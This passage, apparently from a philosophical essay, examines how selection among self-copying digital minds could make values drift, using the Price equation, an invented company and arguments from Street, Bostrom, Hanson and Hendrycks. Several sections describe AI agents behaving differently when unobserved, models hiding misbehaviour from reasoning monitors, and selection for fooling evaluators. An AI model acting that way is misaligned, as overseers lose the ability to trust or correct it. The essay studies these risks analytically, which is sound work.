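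Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, to separate two sources of change in a population's average trait:

change in average z = Cov( f/⟨f⟩, z ) + Σ xˢ(n) · ( z′(n) − z(n) ), summing over all types n.

In the invented company, z is 1 for a lineage mind and 0 for a process mind, f is the number of copies a type leaves, and ⟨f⟩ is the population average. The covariance is positive when minds with the trait leave more copies than average. In the sum, xˢ(n) is a type's share of the population after copying, and z′(n) − z(n) is the average difference between a mind's copies and the mind itself.

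No copy in the company differs from its original, so the sum is always zero and the covariance accounts for all the change. The lineage group's share rises by 0.05 percentage points in the first generation and by 1.2 points in the generation after the groups become equal. An engineer who checks every copy against its original measures only the sum, and will report no drift in any of the 188 generations.

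### Why a majority proves so little

By then, a poll would find that 99 percent of the minds take survival to mean the continuation of their lineage. This reading spread because its holders accepted copying. It would have spread just as fast if it had missed everything the founders cared about, so its popularity is no evidence that it preserves what they valued. The poll also counts the same opinions many times, since everyone in the majority inherited their reading from one of 100 founders.

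Street (2006) made a similar argument about people in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so caring spread. Realists about value, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, then have to explain how this influence relates to those independent truths.

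If the evolution of our values had no relation to the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to be mostly true. Street compared relying on them to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. But that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thought it worse than the simpler hypothesis that certain attitudes helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true.

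One reply is that being selected does not make a value wrong. Parental love spread because it kept children alive, which is no reason to love one's children less. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune developed this reply by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good, then evolution led us to the truth by leading us to think so. If it isn't, we are badly mistaken about value, but realists would have had to worry about that possibility anyway. Skarsaune concluded that in both cases Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

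*Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, discusses an objection from the philosopher Katia Vavova. She argues that if we had to justify our moral beliefs without relying on any belief that selection might have shaped, we would have to do the same for all our other beliefs, and we would have nothing left to reason from. Parfit objected to constructivism, Street's alternative to realism, which holds that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things.

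The digital minds are in a better position than Street's realists. The founders may have left records of what they cared about. If they did, the company can use those records instead of the poll to check whether the lineage reading preserved it, so doubting the majority need not lead to doubting everything. Skarsaune's argument shows that the majority may be right, but it doesn't help the company find out whether it is, because the argument begins by assuming an answer.

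Constructivism doesn't remove the question either. On that view, a mind in the last generation of a lineage may be correct about what is valuable for it, but the founders' value could still have disappeared from the population.

A majority would be better evidence if someone had chosen which minds to copy by checking their translations. If the company had compared every reading with the founders' records and copied only the minds that passed, the poll would be about as trustworthy as that check.

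### How strong would the selection be?

Bostrom worried about such selection long before anyone ran AI agents in large numbers. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he asked how agents that value things like humour, love and art for their own sake would fare against agents that devote all their resources to work and reproduction. He thought the latter might crowd out the former and leave a world that was complex and intelligent but contained nothing we care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of agent could thrive.

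The economist Robin Hanson also expects strong selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that people could make digital minds much faster than the economy could grow, so wages would fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it. Digital minds would then be as vulnerable to poverty and war as our ancestors were several centuries ago. One reader asked whether a virtual world could easily prevent such hardships, especially disease. It could if someone paid for the computers, but a mind that earned too little to rent one would still stop running.

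Hanson, unlike Bostrom, sees a benefit in this pressure. He uses "drift" for changes in a culture's norms that selection fails to correct, and he suspects that human cultures are drifting away from norms that would sustain them, as falling birth rates suggest. Stronger selection among digital minds might fix this. He has a point, since a value can't last if nobody is left to hold it. But the norms that help a population grow need not be the ones its members cared about. In the invented company, for example, selection would correct drift by removing the process minds.

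*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argued that AI systems already meet the three conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Many generations of AI could pass in minutes. Hendrycks expected selfish behaviour to spread even if no AI had selfish intentions, because an agent with weak constraints has more options. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when nobody is looking.

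This is also a problem of translation. While someone watches every action, "obey the law" and "never get caught breaking it" lead to the same conduct. They lead to different conduct when the supervision ends, and customers who look only at results may then order more copies of the agents with the looser reading.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, replied that meeting the three conditions is not enough to predict selfishness. Farmers decide which animals reproduce, and they have often chosen docile ones. People who can foresee the effects of their choices could breed AIs for obedience in the same way. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, so AIs don't have the separate lines of descent on which natural selection works best. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous for AIs to "go feral" and reproduce without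 human supervision.

Domestication is a good answer to the prediction of selfishness, but a weaker one to drift in general. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, which they did not want. The invented company only wanted more workers, but it got a population with a different idea of survival. To prevent that, the company would have had to know that the minds read "survive" in two ways and that the difference affected copying.

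Selection can act on minds that don't reproduce. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who each ran an AI assistant. The assistants played games in groups of 4 or 64, and users whose assistants did badly tended to copy more successful users' choice of model and instructions. The population never became uniform, because some users kept trying new approaches, but it eventually fluctuated around an equilibrium. The simulation was designed to find where such pressures lead and does not predict how quickly a real population would get there.

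The speed depends heavily on whether minds can also change themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations in which behaviour is fixed at birth with populations whose members learn and pass on what they have learned. When behaviour is fixed, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the favoured type starts rare. In the invented company, lineage minds would reach a majority in generation 283 instead of generation 94 if they started as one mind in a million instead of one in a hundred.

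Learning removes this delay. If 5 percent of the remaining process minds adopted the lineage reading in each generation, perhaps because they saw how well its holders were doing, that reading would have a majority after 14 generations even without extra copying. The engineer would notice this change, because individual minds would differ from their earlier selves. Lo and Zhao also modelled agents that generate many variants of themselves and keep whichever scores best. If the scoring has the wrong target, trying more variants only makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

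Selection can also work in people's favour. A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), models AIs that spend some of their resources on helping humans. Helpfulness can survive in the model, although one would expect it to die out because helping leaves an AI with less to spend on copying itself, while rivals benefit from a thriving humanity without contributing. AIs of one lineage share weights and hardware, so a single fault can stop them all. If people restart the helpful ones first, helpful lineages recover from disasters that wipe out their rivals.

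This works only if people can tell fairly accurately which AIs are helpful and the AIs can't easily restart themselves. Neither condition is sure to last. Identifying helpful AIs takes effort, and because everyone shares the benefits, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. AIs may also learn to do their own repairs. Whoever controls copying and repair has a large influence on which values spread, but could lose that influence.

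### Can digital minds hold their values fixed?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take almost the opposite view of the future from Bostrom's. They argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years or longer. Value lock-in is a state in which a set of values stays dominant for a very long time and nobody can easily change it. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could interrupt an institution built for such stability.

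Their case rests partly on digital error correction. Suppose an institution keeps its values in a file at three sites, checks the copies regularly, and, if a bit differs at one site, changes it to match the other two. If each site independently has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting a given bit between checks, the chance that at least two corrupt it is about three in a million. More sites and more frequent checks reduce the risk further. Human institutions have no comparable protection, because every new generation of officials has to learn the founders' values.

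Error correction preserves the wording of a value, though, which an ontological crisis doesn't change. The file may store "the minds shall survive" without an error for a million years and still not specify whether an erased mind survives in its copy.

Exact copying doesn't stop selection. In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors and humans decide how many resources each one gets. Without further assumptions, the population's average fitness can fall, even towards zero. Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of starting a line of "locked" exact copies of itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates at the highest fitness it can reach. Locking protects each line's values, but it also lets the most successful line keep its advantage forever.

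The two views are therefore partly compatible. Bostrom and Hendrycks describe what happens when nobody controls copying, and both thought that enough coordination could prevent it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what a stable institution could achieve, which could include deciding how many copies of each mind to run. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will gain that much control in time to prevent the outcome Bostrom and Hendrycks describe.

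Lock-in may be worse than drift. An institution that locked in its founders' reading of "survive" would also lock in their mistakes, and would prevent minds from changing even when they had good reasons to. Hanson warns that strict control over digital minds might amount to slavery, and that the minds might eventually revolt. He would let their values change about as much, and in about the same ways, as human values would have changed without digital minds, even if the change came much sooner. But human values have never changed through people copying themselves overnight, so it is hard to say how much of the invented company's drift this standard would permit.

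### Comparing lineages that learned in different orders

Safeguards short of lock-in would leave minds more room to change. The company could, for instance, teach separate groups of minds the same facts in different orders. Some would meet a duplicate of themselves before learning how often their software moves between machines, and others would learn about the machines first. If the groups ended up with different readings of "survive", the order of learning would be a likely cause, and nobody should treat any of the readings as required by the evidence.

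The groups must also be free from competition. Two minds drawn at random from the final population would agree 98 percent of the time, because copying has left so few process minds to disagree. Even groups that learned in different orders might come to agree because the same customers chose among them. The company would have to keep every group at a fixed size, avoid copying its members, and count each group once, no matter how many minds elsewhere descended from it.

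If all the groups then came to favour the lineage reading, this would be evidence that reflection can lead minds to support it. As with Orla's copies, the comparison would still not reveal a bias that all the minds shared or a reading that none of them thought of.

The experiment would harm the minds in the groups. They couldn't talk to outsiders or read what they liked, because one persuasive book could spoil the experiment. A mind that had already found a good reason to change might also have to wait until the slowest group had finished. The company could limit the harm by asking for volunteers and letting them leave, though the volunteers might differ from the minds that refused.

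### Keeping earlier versions to consult

If the company had saved all 10,000 founders, it could restart a random hundred of them after 188 generations and ask what they meant by "survive". About 99 would give the process reading, while about 99% of current minds would give the lineage reading. This would reveal the drift that the engineer missed by comparing each copy only with its original. The company needs to save a representative sample of the founders, because an archive of only those with living descendants would consist mostly of lineage minds.

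The founders' answers would not show which reading was better. The majority view among them might reflect a default that a designer chose without much thought. They would also not know what later minds had learned, and if someone taught them, the teacher might steer them as the mining company's handbook steered Orla. A fairer test would be to save the founders before they settled on any reading and let several teachers with different views explain the choice to them.

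Giving earlier versions a veto would greatly restrict later minds' freedom. If American voters of 1789 had been able to veto every later change to the franchise, women in the United States might still be unable to vote. A duty to consult earlier versions without obeying them would be much milder, because it might delay a mind with good reasons for changing but would not stop it.

Consultation is also hard on the founders. A restarted founder would find that everyone it knew had gone or changed, and it might believe that switching it off after the interview would kill it. The company would need either the founder's consent in advance or enough hardware to let it keep running.

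### Recording the reasons for each translation

The company could require a mind to write down why it chose a reading, and attach the record to every copy of that mind. Anyone could then check the reasons for factual errors and count how many minds had thought about the question. If 960,000 lineage minds had inherited their reading from 100 founders, there would be at most 100 separate sets of reasons behind it. If a reading had spread through argument instead, many process minds would have recorded why they changed their view.

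Such records don't reveal reasons that a mind is unaware of or prefers to hide. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao found a similar pattern in their own model of people and AIs. When evaluation is imperfect, harsher penalties can make looking compliant, or escaping control, more advantageous than complying.

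The company should therefore avoid using the records to decide which minds to copy. If it used them that way, minds that wrote persuasive reasons would multiply, whether or not those were their real reasons. Harris proved that if real ability and fooling human evaluators both add to an AI's success, evolution selects for both. He suggested basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would reduce the reward for deception, but it would not protect a value that doesn't affect performance on those tasks.

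A duty to record reasons reduces privacy and could discourage changes that begin before a mind can justify them, like those of Callard's music student. The rule would do less harm if it accepted "I don't know yet" as an answer and let minds keep the details private unless others had a strong reason to see them. Minds could then change without a good argument, as long as they didn't pretend to have had one.

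### Limiting copying

Of these safeguards, only a limit on copying acts directly on the cause. If every mind left the same number of copies, the covariance in the Price equation would be zero and the lineage group would stay at 1 percent. A partial limit would slow the group's growth. If a tax on copies cut its advantage from 5 percent to 1 percent, the group would need 462 generations to reach a majority instead of 94, which would give the company 368 more generations to find out what the founders had wanted.

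Limiting copies doesn't show what anyone values. Selection could also continue without copying, since minds could still imitate successful neighbours, as the 512 simulated users did, and customers could give some minds more running time. A rival company abroad might ignore the limit. The limit's effects also might not last. In Lo and Zhao's model, restrictions can establish helpful behaviour among AIs, but the behaviour gradually erodes after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

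Limits on copying restrict something that may matter a great deal to the minds themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that mass-produced digital minds could collectively gain vast benefits, so a low limit might prevent many good lives. The limit would also apply whether a mind's values had changed for good or bad reasons. A process mind that came to care about its lineage after long and honest thought could keep its new value but could not have the descendants it now wanted.

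The company can't avoid this problem by offering every mind the same number of copies, because process minds would decline and lineage minds would accept. To keep the proportions fixed, it would have to copy process minds against their will or limit lineage minds to the rate that process minds choose. A looser rule could let the proportions change but reserve enough hardware to keep every existing process mind running. Lineage minds could then become a majority, but not by taking over the computers that process minds run on.
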